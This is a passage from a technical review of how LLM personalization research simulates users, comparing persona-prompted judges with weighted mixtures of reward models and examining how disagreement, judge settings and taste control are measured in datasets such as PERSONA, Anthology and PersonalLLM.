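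For the same reason, the 96% figure is hard to interpret. It could mean that GPT-4 writes well for a given person and recognizes the result, or that a second draft after criticism is usually better for anyone. Showing the judge somebody else's profile would help distinguish these explanations. If the rewrite still won 90% of the time with the third-grader's profile in place of the gardener's, very little of the preference would depend on the profile. The researchers did test the profiles in other ways, by removing single attributes and by comparing the judge with people who played the same personas.

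Anyone using PERSONA to develop a method should therefore report how well a rule that always picks the shorter response does on the same pairs. A harder test would collect the rewrites that different personas received for one prompt and have every persona choose among them. Writing quality and length would then no longer favour the same side in every comparison.

### Life stories

*Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2024) replaces the list of attributes with a life story told in the first person. Its method, Anthology, depends on a base model, which is a language model that has not yet been trained to follow instructions. A base model only continues text, so given a question and the start of an answer, it carries on in the voice of someone who might have answered. A chatbot trained to follow instructions tends to answer questions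 about its life in ways the researchers describe as short, evasive and vague.

The researchers kept the prompt plain because they found that more complex or academic wording produced more educated narrators. It began "Tell me about yourself," followed by questions about the speaker's age, where they grew up, what had made them who they were, and what they enjoyed. OpenAI's davinci-002 generated about 10,000 stories from it. One narrator in their sixties remembers going to school hungry while their mother spent the grocery money on roses. A list of attributes would leave out that memory, which may influence how such a person feels about many questions.

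A story written this way may not mention its narrator's income or even sex, so the researchers had to determine each narrator's demographics. They used GPT-4o to search each story for an explicit age, income or level of education. For anything missing, they prompted the base model Llama 3 with the story and the demographic question, then sampled 40 answers. If 36 of the 40 were "female", they assigned the narrator a 0.9 probability of being female. They kept these probabilities instead of choosing one answer.

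Next, they matched stories to the respondents of a real survey. They scored each match by multiplying the probabilities that the narrator has each of the respondent's traits. For example, if the respondent is a woman over 65 with a college degree, a story whose narrator has those traits with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. A story with probabilities 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9 scores 0.49, so it is a better match even though its narrator is less likely to be a woman. In greedy matching, each respondent gets the story with the highest score, even if other respondents have it too. The alternative gives each respondent a different story and maximizes the total score, so some respondents get a worse match.

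Greedy matching gives respondents with identical traits the same story, except when there are ties. The researchers then append each respondent's traits to the story, so two such people become the same simulated user, and any difference between their answers comes from random sampling.

The model then answered six to eight multiple-choice questions from each of three surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, with about 2,500 respondents per survey. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real answers, averaged over the questions, with greedy matching for the life stories. This distance measures how much of one distribution must move, and how far, to match the other. If neighbouring answers are one unit apart and a fifth of the simulated respondents must move by one answer, the distance is 0.2. The simpler profiles contain the same demographic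 traits, either as a few sentences or as questions and answers.

| Model and profile | Biomedicine and food | Politics | AI and human enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, short biography | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B, questions and answers | 0.238 | 0.371 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3 70B, life story | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, short biography | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, questions and answers | 0.347 | 0.429 | 0.395 |
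| Mixtral 8x22B, life story | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| Two random halves of the real respondents | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

With Llama, life stories came closest to the real answers on all three surveys, but they beat the better simple profile by only 3% to 10%. With Mixtral, a few sentences of demographics beat the life story on two of the three surveys, by a wide margin on the last. The researchers also tried stories that a model wrote to fit a respondent's traits. These did best on two surveys with Mixtral, but did worse than the freely written stories on all three with Llama. The paper's claim that Anthology consistently outperforms other methods is too strong for these results. Even Llama's best result is more than three times as far from the real answers as one half of the respondents' answers are from the other half's.

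In their abstract, Moon and colleagues report improvements of up to 18% in matching people's answers and 27% in matching the correlations between them. The same percentages appear later in the paper, where they compare greedy matching with assigning stories at random. Choosing the right story seems to matter more than having one. With random matching, Llama's distance on the first survey was 0.270, worse than the 0.254 it achieved with a short biography and no story.

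On the same survey, Llama's distance with life stories also differed by age, at 0.200 for respondents under 50 and 0.303 for those over 64. The researchers connect this to earlier findings that language models' answers lean towards younger people, and a richer profile evidently doesn't remove that lean.

These are opinion surveys, and choosing between two chatbot responses is a different task. The same set-up would still work, with the prompt and responses placed after the story as a multiple-choice question. *Anamnesis*, a platform built on Anthology, makes this fairly easy. According to *Anamnesis* (2026), the software generates the stories from interview questions, balances their demographics and runs any set of questions on them.

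### Newer sources of profiles

Later work has mostly tried to make profiles more detailed or to tie them more closely to real people. In *DeepPersona*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) extracted a tree of 8,496 human attributes from conversations with chatbots, then had a language model fill in attributes one at a time, keeping each consistent with the earlier ones. They drew values such as age and occupation from tables, because a model choosing these values tends to default to the majority culture. According to the abstract, each persona has hundreds of attributes, but GPT-4o counted an average of 51 explicit ones, compared with 4 in PersonaHub.

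NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas* (2025) increased the scale of census-based profiles. It began with an American set based on census data and research on names and personality, and has since grown to about 53 million personas in seven countries, according to NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas*. A statistical model samples the attributes and a language model writes the text, so the population's proportions don't depend on the language model's tendencies.

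Another approach builds profiles from what people have written. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild*, Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026) took two million posts from the social network Bluesky, had a language model note what each post revealed about its author, and condensed the notes on each author into a short biography. Training on these biographies predicted people's tastes in films and books better than training on invented ones. It did not improve predictions of the choices of PRISM's participants. The researchers blame the format, because fitting the biographies into PRISM's fixed categories removed much of the detail.

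### How the judge's settings change the users

Two researchers with the same profiles and responses can get different simulated users, because the judge's output depends on how they prompt it.

The judge can compare responses in pairs or score them one at a time. Eight responses need eight scores but 28 pairwise comparisons. Scores always give a consistent ranking, while a judge that compares pairs may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which leaves the simulated user without a favourite. But comparisons make the judge choose between responses that differ only slightly, whereas a chatbot that rates responses from 1 to 10 will often give several of them the same number.

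Zollo and colleagues used a reward model rather than a chatbot to score responses for their persona users. They added the persona to the prompt of FsfairX, one of the ten base reward models in PersonalLLM. Reward models aren't usually trained to change their scores based on a description of the user, such as "retired teacher", so they may respond to a profile less than a model that can play a role. The results of any comparison between these persona users and mixture users therefore depend partly on FsfairX.

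Language models often favour an option because of its position in the list, and the effect on a simulated population depends on how the researcher orders the options. If a judge ignores the profile and always picks the first response, all the personas agree when they are given the same order, but any two agree on a pair only half the time when each is given a random order. The population can therefore look unanimous or very diverse even though the profiles have no effect. Asking each question twice, with the responses swapped, and treating a changed answer as a tie removes the problem but doubles the number of queries. Moon and colleagues followed Pew's practice and randomly reversed or shuffled the answers, which balances out the effect on the average but not for one user on one question.

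They also asked their questions in sequence, so the model had its earlier answers in context. People taking a survey remember their earlier answers too, but a weak model may just repeat them. The smaller Llama 3 8B scored 0.78 for internal consistency in one condition, about the same as the real respondents, but its answers matched theirs much less closely than the larger model's did. The researchers attributed its consistency to repetition. Giving a judge each pair in a fresh prompt prevents it from copying its last answer, but also from using its answer about a similar pair.

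Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model chooses among its possible answers. If p is the probability that the model gives to response A over B at temperature 1, then at temperature T it picks A with probability

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

A judge that gives A a 60% probability picks it 60% of the time at temperature 1 and 69% of the time at 0.5. At temperature zero, it always picks A. Li and colleagues used this last setting, called greedy decoding, to label their training data.

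Suppose that the judge gives each of 100 personas a 60% probability of choosing A. With greedy decoding, all 100 choose A. At temperature 1, about 40 choose B, but a different 40 each time, so a personalization method has no stable preference for B to learn. Now suppose that half the personas have a 51% probability of choosing A and the other half have a 51% probability of choosing B. Greedy decoding turns this tiny difference into a perfect split. Since neither setting suits every purpose, it is safer to record the probability itself, by sampling each persona's answer repeatedly. Forty samples estimate it with a standard error of about 8 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a firm preference from no preference.

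The choice of judge probably matters most. Moon and colleagues kept the same life stories but replaced the base version of Llama 3 70B with the version trained to follow instructions, and the distance from real answers on the first survey rose from 0.227 to 0.413. With Mixtral, it rose from 0.247 to 0.472. The researchers suspect that this training pushes a model towards a single helpful personality, which then shows in its answers whatever the profile.

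However, Yun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sleepless Nights, Sugary Days*, cite a study in which instruction-trained models displayed requested personality traits more reliably than base models did. The two findings are compatible, because a model may be good at acting out a named trait and still be bad at reproducing the spread of opinion in a population, where much of what divides people is not in the profile. An instruction-trained judge is therefore a reasonable choice for profiles that state preferences, but a riskier one for profiles that tell life stories.

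In PERSONA, GPT-4 filters the profiles, writes part of them, answers the prompts, rewrites the answers and judges them. Castricato and colleagues chose to use one model throughout so that differences in ability between models wouldn't affect the results and the benchmark would be easy to reproduce. But if GPT-4 relies on a stereotype of what a 73-year-old Filipino American woman likes, it will write answers that fit the stereotype and then judge them favorably. A judge from a different developer would expose some of these assumptions, though models trained on similar text may share many of them.

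## Which kind of population disagrees more?

In what seems to be the only direct comparison, mixture users disagreed with each other far more than persona users did. Zollo and colleagues ran it to check that PersonalLLM's users were diverse enough for testing personalization methods. Much of the difference may come from the judge they used for the persona users.

### The PersonalLLM comparison

Both kinds of user chose among the same eight responses to each of PersonalLLM's 1,000 test prompts. The researchers created three populations of 1,000 mixture users, with α set to 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. They also drew 500 one-line personas at random from PersonaHub and had the reward model FsfairX score the responses for each one.

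| Result | Mixture users | Persona users |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which one response won a majority of votes | about 50% | close to 90% |
| Prompts on which at least five responses had a supporter | about 60% | about 30% |
| Votes across the eight language models that wrote the responses | spread fairly widely | concentrated on four |

The paper gives one rounded figure for mixture users, not one for each value of α. Disagreement fell as α rose, as expected. The effect is moderate between 0.01 and 0.1, because the variance of users' score gaps at 0.1 is still 55% of its value at 0.01. With α at 100, mixture users would agree on nearly everything and might well disagree less than the persona users did. The result therefore applies only to mixture users at low α.

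Even these mixture users agreed much more than chance would predict. If each user followed one base model and the ten models picked their top responses at random, at least five different responses would be chosen by some user on 94% of prompts, and a majority of users would choose the same response on fewer than 4%. The actual figures were about 60% and 50%, which suggests that the ten reward models score responses in similar ways.

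### Ways to measure disagreement

Zollo and colleagues describe the persona users' preferences in their introduction as "only half as diverse". That fits the share of prompts on which at least five responses had support, which was 30% for the personas and 60% for the reward-model mixtures. But the share on which no response won a majority was about 10% for the personas and 50% for the mixtures, a fivefold difference.

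Two measures of disagreement can rank the same populations in opposite orders. In the invented example below, population X gives 93% of its votes to one response and 1% to each of the other seven. Population Y splits its votes evenly between two responses.

| Measure | Population X | Population Y |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes for the most popular response | 93% | 50% |
| Responses with at least one supporter | 8 | 2 |
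| Entropy of the votes | 0.56 bits | 1 bit |
| Chance that two random users disagree | 13% | 50% |

X looks more diverse if we count supported responses and less diverse on every other measure. That count also favours larger populations. If one user in a thousand would choose a certain response, a sample of 1,000 users has a 63% chance of including such a user, and a sample of 500 has a 39% chance. The persona population was half the size of each mixture population, so its size may explain some of the gap between 30% and 60%. Comparing 500 users of each kind would remove this problem.

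Entropy takes all the votes into account. If p is the share of votes for a response, the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the responses with any votes. It is zero when everyone agrees and 3 bits when the votes are spread evenly over eight responses. Zollo and colleagues used it, with α at 0.05, to show that mixture users disagree more on subjective prompts than on factual ones. Random votes would have the same entropy on both kinds of prompt, so the mixture users' disagreement is not entirely arbitrary.

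The chance that two random users disagree, 1 − Σ p², is easier to interpret and doesn't depend systematically on the number of users. Castricato and colleagues used a related measure, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two users would agree 82% of the time by chance and actually agree 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

The researchers used kappa to measure how much each profile attribute matters. For each attribute, they made 40 short personas, each with three other attributes, then added the attribute to a copy of each persona and compared the two versions' choices on 20 questions. A low kappa meant that the addition had changed many choices. No single attribute dominated. This test measures which parts of a profile affect the judge, but not how much whole personas disagree over a shared set of responses.

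### Ten judges against one

FsfairX determines the preferences of all 500 persona users and is also one of the ten base reward models used to build the mixture users. At α = 0.05, it has the largest weight in about a tenth of mixture users. The experiment therefore compared users built from ten reward models with users built from only one of those ten, with a different line of text added to its input for each persona. If that line had not affected FsfairX's scores, all 500 persona users would have had identical preferences, however different their personas were.

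The personas did affect FsfairX's scores, because on about 30% of prompts five or more responses were each the favourite of at least one persona. But this doesn't show that the scores reflected the people described. Almost any extra sentence can shift a reward model's scores slightly, and a slight shift is enough to change the favourite when two responses are nearly tied. Replacing the personas with irrelevant sentences of the same length would show how many of the changes have nothing to do with the person.

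Another useful control would be to run FsfairX without a persona. If the personas mostly chose the response that FsfairX already scored highest, the comparison mainly measured how little a short description changes this reward model's choices. The concentration of votes on four of the eight response writers is consistent with that, since FsfairX may give those four the highest scores even without a persona.

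The profiles were also a weak test of persona users, because PersonaHub's short descriptions rarely mention what kind of response the person prefers. Zollo and colleagues did not try narrative personas or a chatbot judge. The fairest follow-up would keep PersonalLLM's eight responses and give both short and long profiles to both FsfairX and a capable chatbot, to separate the effect of the profile from that of the judge. No later study seems to have done this alongside mixture users on the same responses.

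The mixture users may have had an unfair advantage too, if the researchers added the cost model's scores without reversing their sign.

### The common part and the user-specific part

A single formula helps explain why the two methods produce different amounts of disagreement. When a user compares response A with response B, the gap between the user's two scores is

gap = common part + user-specific part

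The common part is the average gap over all users, and the user-specific part is the difference between one user's gap and that average. If the common part favours A, a user prefers B only when their user-specific part favours B by a larger amount.

Suppose the common gap is 2 in favour of A, and the user-specific parts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A user then prefers B only if their own part is below −2, which is true of about 2.3% of users. In general, if the common gap in favour of A is c and the standard deviation is s, the share of users who prefer B is Φ(−c/s), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

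| Common gap divided by standard deviation | Users who dissent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% |

How much simulated users disagree depends only on the ratio of the user-specific part of their scores to the common part. Doubling all the scores doubles both parts, so nobody's choice changes. To produce more disagreement, a researcher has to reduce the common part or make users differ more.

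For a mixture user, the common part is the unweighted average of the base models' gaps. The user-specific part comes from how the user's weights differ from equal weights, and for ten models it is Σ (w_b − 1/10) · d_b. When the base models disagree, their gaps partly cancel in the average, so the common part is small. The user-specific part is large because the user's gap then depends heavily on which models get the most weight.

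In the earlier example, six base models scored A one point higher and four scored B one point higher. The common part is 0.2, and at α = 0.05 the standard deviation is 0.8. The formula predicts that 40% of users will prefer B, close to the exact figure of 39%. The formula is less reliable when one base model has a much larger gap than the others, because the users' gaps then no longer resemble a bell curve.

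For persona users, the common part is whatever the judge scores highly regardless of the profile, such as clear structure, a warm tone or a particular length. Every persona has the same judge, so no other judge's scores can offset this preference. A profile changes the choice only if it shifts the scores by more than the gap the two responses would have without it. The retired history teacher's love of museums may be enough to put the Colosseum ahead of pizza, but it gives the judge no reason to prefer one list of words that rhyme with "cat" to another.

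*Measure what Matters* (2025) tested a language model playing various personas by describing situations and asking what to do. The situation explained about 39% of the variation in the answers. The persona explained only 3.7%, which is small but more than chance would produce. That figure is a lower bound on the persona's effect because it covers only a persona's average tendency across all situations. If a cautious persona and a bold one answer differently only in emergencies, most of that difference is counted as unexplained variation.

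### Would a better judge or a longer profile help?

The formula suggests that changing the judge should produce more disagreement than changing the profile, and some evidence from outside preference data supports this. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each labelled the same 825 utterances three times, once as each of two experts and once without a persona. Labels from one model under different personas were more alike than labels from different models under the same persona. But the experiment had only two personas, and labelling depends less on taste than choosing between responses does.

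Several language models used as judges can still agree with each other more than people do. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) compared how language models and people judged responses to personalized prompts from a given user's point of view. Excluding ties, the language models agreed with each other on individual qualities of the responses 91.7% of the time, while the people agreed 58.0% of the time. The sample was small and the researchers had selected cases with high consensus, so the size of this difference is very uncertain.

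A more capable judge may not respond more to a profile either. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) had language models rate the relevance of search results while playing different kinds of assessor. Most models' ratings stayed close to those they gave without a persona. The ratings from two of the smaller models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, varied more. This could mean that personas influence small models more, but it could equally mean that changing the prompt makes small models less reliable.

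Adding detail to personas does not necessarily increase disagreement either. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), a paper on using simulated people in design research, compared personas with no features to detailed ones based on the original participants' demographics and personalities. The two kinds of personas had remarkably similar preferences. This weakens the case for expecting narrative personas to disagree much more, although a life story contains different information from a list of traits.

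Personas that bear directly on a choice can often change a judge's initial preference. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025), language models wrote a persona for each of two responses to explain why someone might prefer it. After reading both personas, the models abandoned their original preference in 36% of cases when they had favoured the response that the dataset marked as chosen, and in 49% when they had favoured the rejected one. These figures don't measure disagreement in a population, because a simulated user with a persona doesn't ordinarily read arguments for both sides.

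*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) provides the best evidence that persona users can disagree substantially. Its TutorDuel benchmark uses simulated students, each with a profile describing their background and preferences. Some profiles combine traits such as the preferred length, tone and type of explanation. A language model answered each question in six teaching styles, including a rigorous proof, a set of guiding questions and a short cheat sheet. The judge, gpt-6-luna, then read a student's profile and compared the six answers in pairs.

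The researchers calculated how much of the variation in the judge's scores came from preferences all students shared and how much came from differences between profiles.

| Student population | Shared by all students | Specific to the profile |
|---|---|---|
| The eight profiles used in development, on new topics | 20.5% | 28.2% |
| Eight new handwritten profiles | 7.1% | 50.3% |
| 350 combinations of traits | 13.1% | 30.4% |
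| 350 combinations of traits, with added quirks | 13.0% | 34.5% |

The profile-specific part is larger than the shared part in every population. If both parts are normally distributed, these figures imply that a student's overall preference between two teaching styles goes against the shared preference about 28% to 39% of the time. This estimate is rough because most of the remaining variation comes from differences between questions, and some of that may also be common to all students.

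TutorDuel is a much more favourable test for persona users than PersonalLLM. Its six answers differ in the ways that the profiles mention, so a student who wants short explanations has an obvious reason to choose the cheat sheet. In PersonalLLM, all eight responses are models' attempts at a good general answer, and PersonaHub's personas rarely include preferences. TutorDuel has no mixture users, so it can't be used to compare how much disagreement the two methods produce. But its results make it hard to attribute PersonalLLM's low persona diversity to written profiles in general.

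### Disagreement in three datasets

Dong and colleagues measured disagreement in three preference datasets that contain different kinds of users. A pair of responses counts as some disagreement if users don't all choose the same response, and as strong disagreement if at least 30% of users disagree with the majority. The last column gives the range of individual users' agreement with the majority vote.

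| Dataset | Users | Some disagreement | Strong disagreement | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized Soups | 6 simulated users with stated preferences | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 base reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | 5 human annotators | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

In the table, simulated users of both kinds disagree more than people do, but the datasets contain different prompts and responses, which could explain some or all of the difference. The PersonalLLM row also covers eight base models, each acting as a single user. Users made by mixing those models' scores would disagree less.

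The number of users also affects the figures. If every user independently dissents on 10% of pairs, five users will show some disagreement on 41% of pairs and eight users on 57%. The measure of strong disagreement is biased the other way, because the 30% threshold requires two dissenters out of five but three out of eight. At the same rate of dissent, five users show strong disagreement on 8% of pairs and eight users on only 4%. The chance that two random users disagree is 18% in both cases, so this chance is a better basis for comparing datasets.

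Personalized Soups shows near-total disagreement because it gives users opposite preferences, which Dong and colleagues call an artifact of the design. It has three dimensions with two opposing preferences each, and these six preferences match the number of users in the table. If each user holds one of them and opposing users always choose different responses, every vote is a three-three tie. Each user then agrees with the "majority" about half the time, depending on how the researchers break ties. That would explain both the 98% strong disagreement and the narrow range of 51% to 59%.

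In PersonalLLM, one unusual reward model accounts for much of the disagreement. It agrees with the majority on only 33% of pairs, and the other 67% count as showing some disagreement even if the remaining seven models are unanimous. On another 20% of pairs, the models disagree but this one is in the majority. This helps explain why the dataset has some disagreement on 87% of pairs but strong disagreement on only 16%.

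A user who picked responses at random would agree with the majority about half the time. Agreement of 33% therefore suggests that this user's preferences systematically oppose the others', as the cost model's would if nobody reversed the sign of its scores. If this user is the cost model, reversing the sign would raise its agreement to roughly 67% and remove the most extreme minority user from the dataset.

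By contrast, the five human annotators disagree on only about half the pairs, but they disagree strongly on more than half of those. If each annotator had dissented independently at about 12.6%, the rate that produces 49% disagreement, they would have disagreed strongly on 12% of pairs instead of 27%. Human disagreement in this dataset is therefore concentrated on certain pairs, which a single average rate of dissent would not show.

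### Why more disagreement isn't always better

Researchers can easily create more disagreement. *PAFO* (2026), a paper on treating users fairly in personalized reward modelling, set α to 0.001 to give PersonalLLM's users stronger preferences. At that value, nearly every user is a copy of one base model, so its 100 users represent about ten tastes, with around ten users each. This may suit a test of fairness between distinct groups, but the extra disagreement comes from the researchers' choice of α, not from evidence about people.

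Negative weights would increase disagreement further, because a user could dislike whatever a base model rewards. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) allows negative weights in a method for learning users' preferences. On synthetic users with opposing tastes, this method reached 89% accuracy with a single shared dimension of taste, while a method restricted to positive weights did no better than guessing. Negative weights make sense for a neutral quality such as formality, but on a general reward model they could produce users who prefer inaccurate or unhelpful answers.

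Persona users can also appear to disagree because the order in which their judge reads the options affects its choice. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o rank four conversations on behalf of real participants, it ranked the first one it read highest 33.8% of the time and the last one only 15.0% of the time. When GPT-4o also held the conversations itself, the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%. Kirk and colleagues randomized the order in each trial, so GPT-4o could easily pick different favourites for two personas with identical tastes. Puech and colleagues reduced this problem by asking about every pair in both orders.

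For most purposes, simulated users need to disagree about the same things as people. Suppose that people split evenly on half of all prompts and agree completely on the rest. Simulated users who split 85% to 15% on every prompt would disagree about as often on average. But a personalization method developed on them would learn to personalize answers to prompts on which people agree, and would underestimate how much people differ on the others.

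The existing evidence on persona users is discouraging. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) compared disagreement between groups of people with the differences between personas meant to represent them, using tasks on the appeal of websites, survey opinions and moral dilemmas. On the opinion and moral tasks, the correlation between human and simulated differences was weak or negative for most models, so groups that differed strongly in real life did not reliably differ strongly in the simulation.

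*What Would GPT Click* (2026) simulated participants in website tests and found a similar result. The simulated answers to closed questions matched people's answers in only a few cases, where the people almost all agreed. Such simulated users are therefore least accurate on questions that people disagree about, which are the ones where personalization is useful.

It isn't certain how much stable disagreement there is among real users for simulated users to reproduce. Eldagla and colleagues split each user's preferences into a part shared by the population and a personal part, much as in the formula above. The personal part did not reliably improve predictions of new choices in either PRISM or Community Alignment, the two datasets of real people's preferences. In the study's synthetic population, a user's own preferences predicted that user's choices 40 percentage points more accurately than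 another user's preferences did.

The method can detect individual tastes when they are strong enough. When the researchers added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with the same number of choices per person. Real people's tastes may be weaker than the artificial one, or may depend on the topic in ways the method can't capture. The method also relies on one reward model's internal representation of the responses, which may leave out some qualities people disagree about. The result counts against assuming that the most divided simulated population is the most realistic, but it doesn't show that people all want the same thing.

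Community Alignment would allow a more direct test, because at least ten people judged the same responses to 2,582 of its prompts. Researchers could have mixture users and persona users choose from those responses, then check whether each population disagrees on the same prompts as the people did. Ten people give only a rough estimate of disagreement on any one prompt, but thousands of prompts should be enough to show which population matches people more closely.

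## How precisely can a researcher control what the users want?

To make simulated users disagree about the same things as people, a researcher needs three kinds of control over them. Population control means setting how many users there are, how they cluster and how similar any two of them are. Taste control means deciding what a user likes, such as short answers without jargon. Repeatability means getting the same choices from the same user next month or in another laboratory. Mixture users are strong on population control and repeatability but weak on taste control. Researchers can easily ask for a taste when they write a persona, but it is much harder to get that taste without introducing other preferences.

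### What the weights fix exactly

A researcher who wants 900 mixture users in a majority and 100 in a minority can draw them that way. In the lottery described earlier, every base model starts with the same number of tickets. Unequal numbers produce a cluster. Suppose model 1 starts with 49.5 tickets and each of the other nine with 5.5. Users in this cluster give model 1 half their weight on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. In general, if the centre of a cluster gives model b the weight m_b and the lottery starts with s tickets, then

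Var(w_b) = m_b(1 − m_b) / (s + 1)

Fewer tickets in the same proportions make a looser cluster with the same centre.

The weights also limit how far two users can differ. Suppose two users share 90% of their weight, so that changing one into the other means moving a tenth of the weight between base models. For any two responses, the users' score gaps then differ by at most a tenth of the range of the base models' gaps. If the base models' gaps run from −1 to 2, the users' gaps are at most 0.3 apart, so when one user prefers response A by more than 0.3, the other must prefer A too. The one-tenth limit holds for every prompt, including new ones.

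A researcher can also set how often two users agree. Suppose the weights shift gradually from one user's to another's. The gap between any two responses' scores changes linearly, so the preference between them flips at most once. Agreement with the first user therefore starts at 100% and never rises during the shift. If the two original users agree on 60% of pairs, some weights between theirs produce a user who agrees with the first on very nearly 80%, and the researcher can find those weights using only the stored scores.

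Making the same shift gradually simulates a person whose tastes change. Zollo and colleagues suggest simulating changing preferences as an extension of PersonalLLM. In the earlier example, a user with a weight of 0.9 on the first reward model chose Naples over Milan. If that weight falls by 0.01 after every conversation, the two cities tie after ten conversations and Milan leads after eleven. A tester would know exactly when the right answer changed and could count how many conversations a personalization method needed to detect the change.

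### Finding out what a mixture user likes

None of the ten weights that define a user in PersonalLLM represents a dislike of jargon. Unless one of the base reward models happens to measure jargon, a researcher can only check whether a user dislikes it after creating that user.

Zollo and colleagues made this kind of check with the regressions mentioned earlier, which distinguish each user's favourite responses from their least favourite. One regression used seven features of content and tone (formality, educational value and five emotions such as joy and caring), which existing classifiers scored. Another used seven features that software can count, including words, punctuation marks and list items. They call the models logistic in the main text and linear in the appendix, but either way a positive coefficient means the feature is more common among the user's favourites.

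The finding that length had no uniform effect is hard to interpret. The counts of words, different words and punctuation marks all rise in longer responses, so the regression may split one preference for length among several coefficients. A coefficient near zero for the word count therefore doesn't show that a user is indifferent to long answers. The regressions also leave out the six responses between the best and the worst.

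A researcher could use such coefficients to choose users, for example by keeping only those who strongly dislike formality. At α = 0.05 this would often mean choosing one or two base models, because most users follow one model closely.

A small change to the method would allow more direct control. Instead of predicting favourites, the researcher could fit an ordinary linear regression to each base model's scores. A mixture user's coefficient for any feature is then the weighted average of the base models' coefficients, with the user's own weights:

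β_user = Σ w_b · β_b

Suppose the ten base models' coefficients for jargon run from −0.2 to 0.4. The researcher can find weights that give a user a coefficient of −0.1, but none that give −0.5. Ten weights that add up to 1 leave nine free choices, so the researcher can set the coefficients of at most nine features at once, and often fewer because no weight can be negative. A coefficient also describes only a tendency, so a user with a negative coefficient for jargon will still choose a response full of it if the base models score that response highly for other reasons.

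### Reward models for named qualities

Another solution is to start from reward models that measure named qualities. HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset, contains human ratings of responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and a researcher can train a model to predict each rating. The reward model ArmoRM scores a longer list of qualities separately, then combines the scores. If a researcher combines them using a different set of weights for each user instead, each weight is how much that user values a named quality. For example, a user with a negative weight on verbosity prefers the shorter of two otherwise equal responses.

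But the range of tastes becomes much narrower. Nearly everyone wants responses to be correct and coherent, so only complexity and verbosity are clearly matters of taste among HelpSteer2's five qualities. No combination of the five produces a simulated user who likes jokes or would rather read about museums than food. General-purpose reward models may contain such preferences, even if nobody can locate them.

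A weighted sum of named qualities also can't represent a preference for a moderate amount of a quality. A simulated user with a positive weight on verbosity always wants more words, and one with a negative weight always wants fewer. Representing someone who likes answers of about 200 words takes a different formula, such as a penalty that grows with the distance from 200. A researcher can add one, but has to anticipate every quality for which people prefer a middle value.

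### Asking for a taste in words

Persona users have no such limits on what a researcher can ask for. The researcher can write "The user dislikes jargon" or "The user likes answers of about 200 words", but the instruction is useful only if it changes the judge's choices as intended.

The attribute test by Castricato and colleagues, described earlier, addresses part of this question by measuring how much adding one attribute changes a persona's choices. The researchers first rewrote the baseline answers to suit each persona.

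Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can be misleading here because it depends on how one-sided the choices are. Suppose the original persona picks the rewritten answer on all 20 questions and the copy picks it on 19. They agree on 95% of questions, but agreement expected by chance is also 95%, so kappa is 0. Now suppose the original picks the rewritten answer on 10 questions and the copy picks it on those 10 plus one more. Agreement is still 95%, but chance agreement is only 50%, so kappa is 0.9. One changed answer can therefore make an attribute look decisive or almost irrelevant. In PERSONA's main dataset, GPT-4 picked the rewrite 96% of the time. If its choices in this test were nearly as one-sided, low values of kappa may reflect very few changed answers.

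The test also counts every choice that changes when the persona gains an interest in gardening, whether or not a gardener would make the new choice. Some attributes may not affect the answers to most questions. In another experiment, Castricato and colleagues had language models summarize the relevant parts of a persona before answering a question on its behalf. The summaries left out age and lifestyle most often.

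### Does the request take effect alone?

An instruction can have its intended effect and also change other preferences. A researcher who adds "prefers detailed explanations" to a profile may also get a user who dislikes humour, because the judge associates the two. Any comparison between users with and without the instruction would then reflect both preferences.

*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for side effects of this kind. In its main example, the profile describes a user who either seeks or avoids risk, and a language model playing that user makes two choices. The user's attitude to risk should affect the choice between a region with variable sales and one with stable sales. It should not affect the choice between two phone cases that differ only in colour, vivid tangerine or muted pewter. The researchers recorded the probability of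 each choice under both attitudes to risk. If the probability of choosing tangerine is 70% for the risk-seeker and 40% for the risk-avoider, the side effect is 30 percentage points. The researchers counted any side effect above 15 points as a failure.

The test used three versions of the profile. One didn't mention colour, one stated a preference for vivid or muted colours, and one said that the user had no consistent leaning. Across five open models and 477 invented decision settings, stating a preference reduced the side effects to at most 3.6% of settings for any model. Stating that the user had no preference left them in 37.7% to 76.3% of settings, depending on the model. In 1,237 of the 1,240 cases where both this version and the one that didn't mention colour produced a large shift, the two shifts went in the same direction. Saying that the user had no preference evidently didn't remove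 the original association.

A user with no view on colour could pick tangerine 90% of the time and still count as neutral, provided that this rate stayed the same when the attitude to risk changed.

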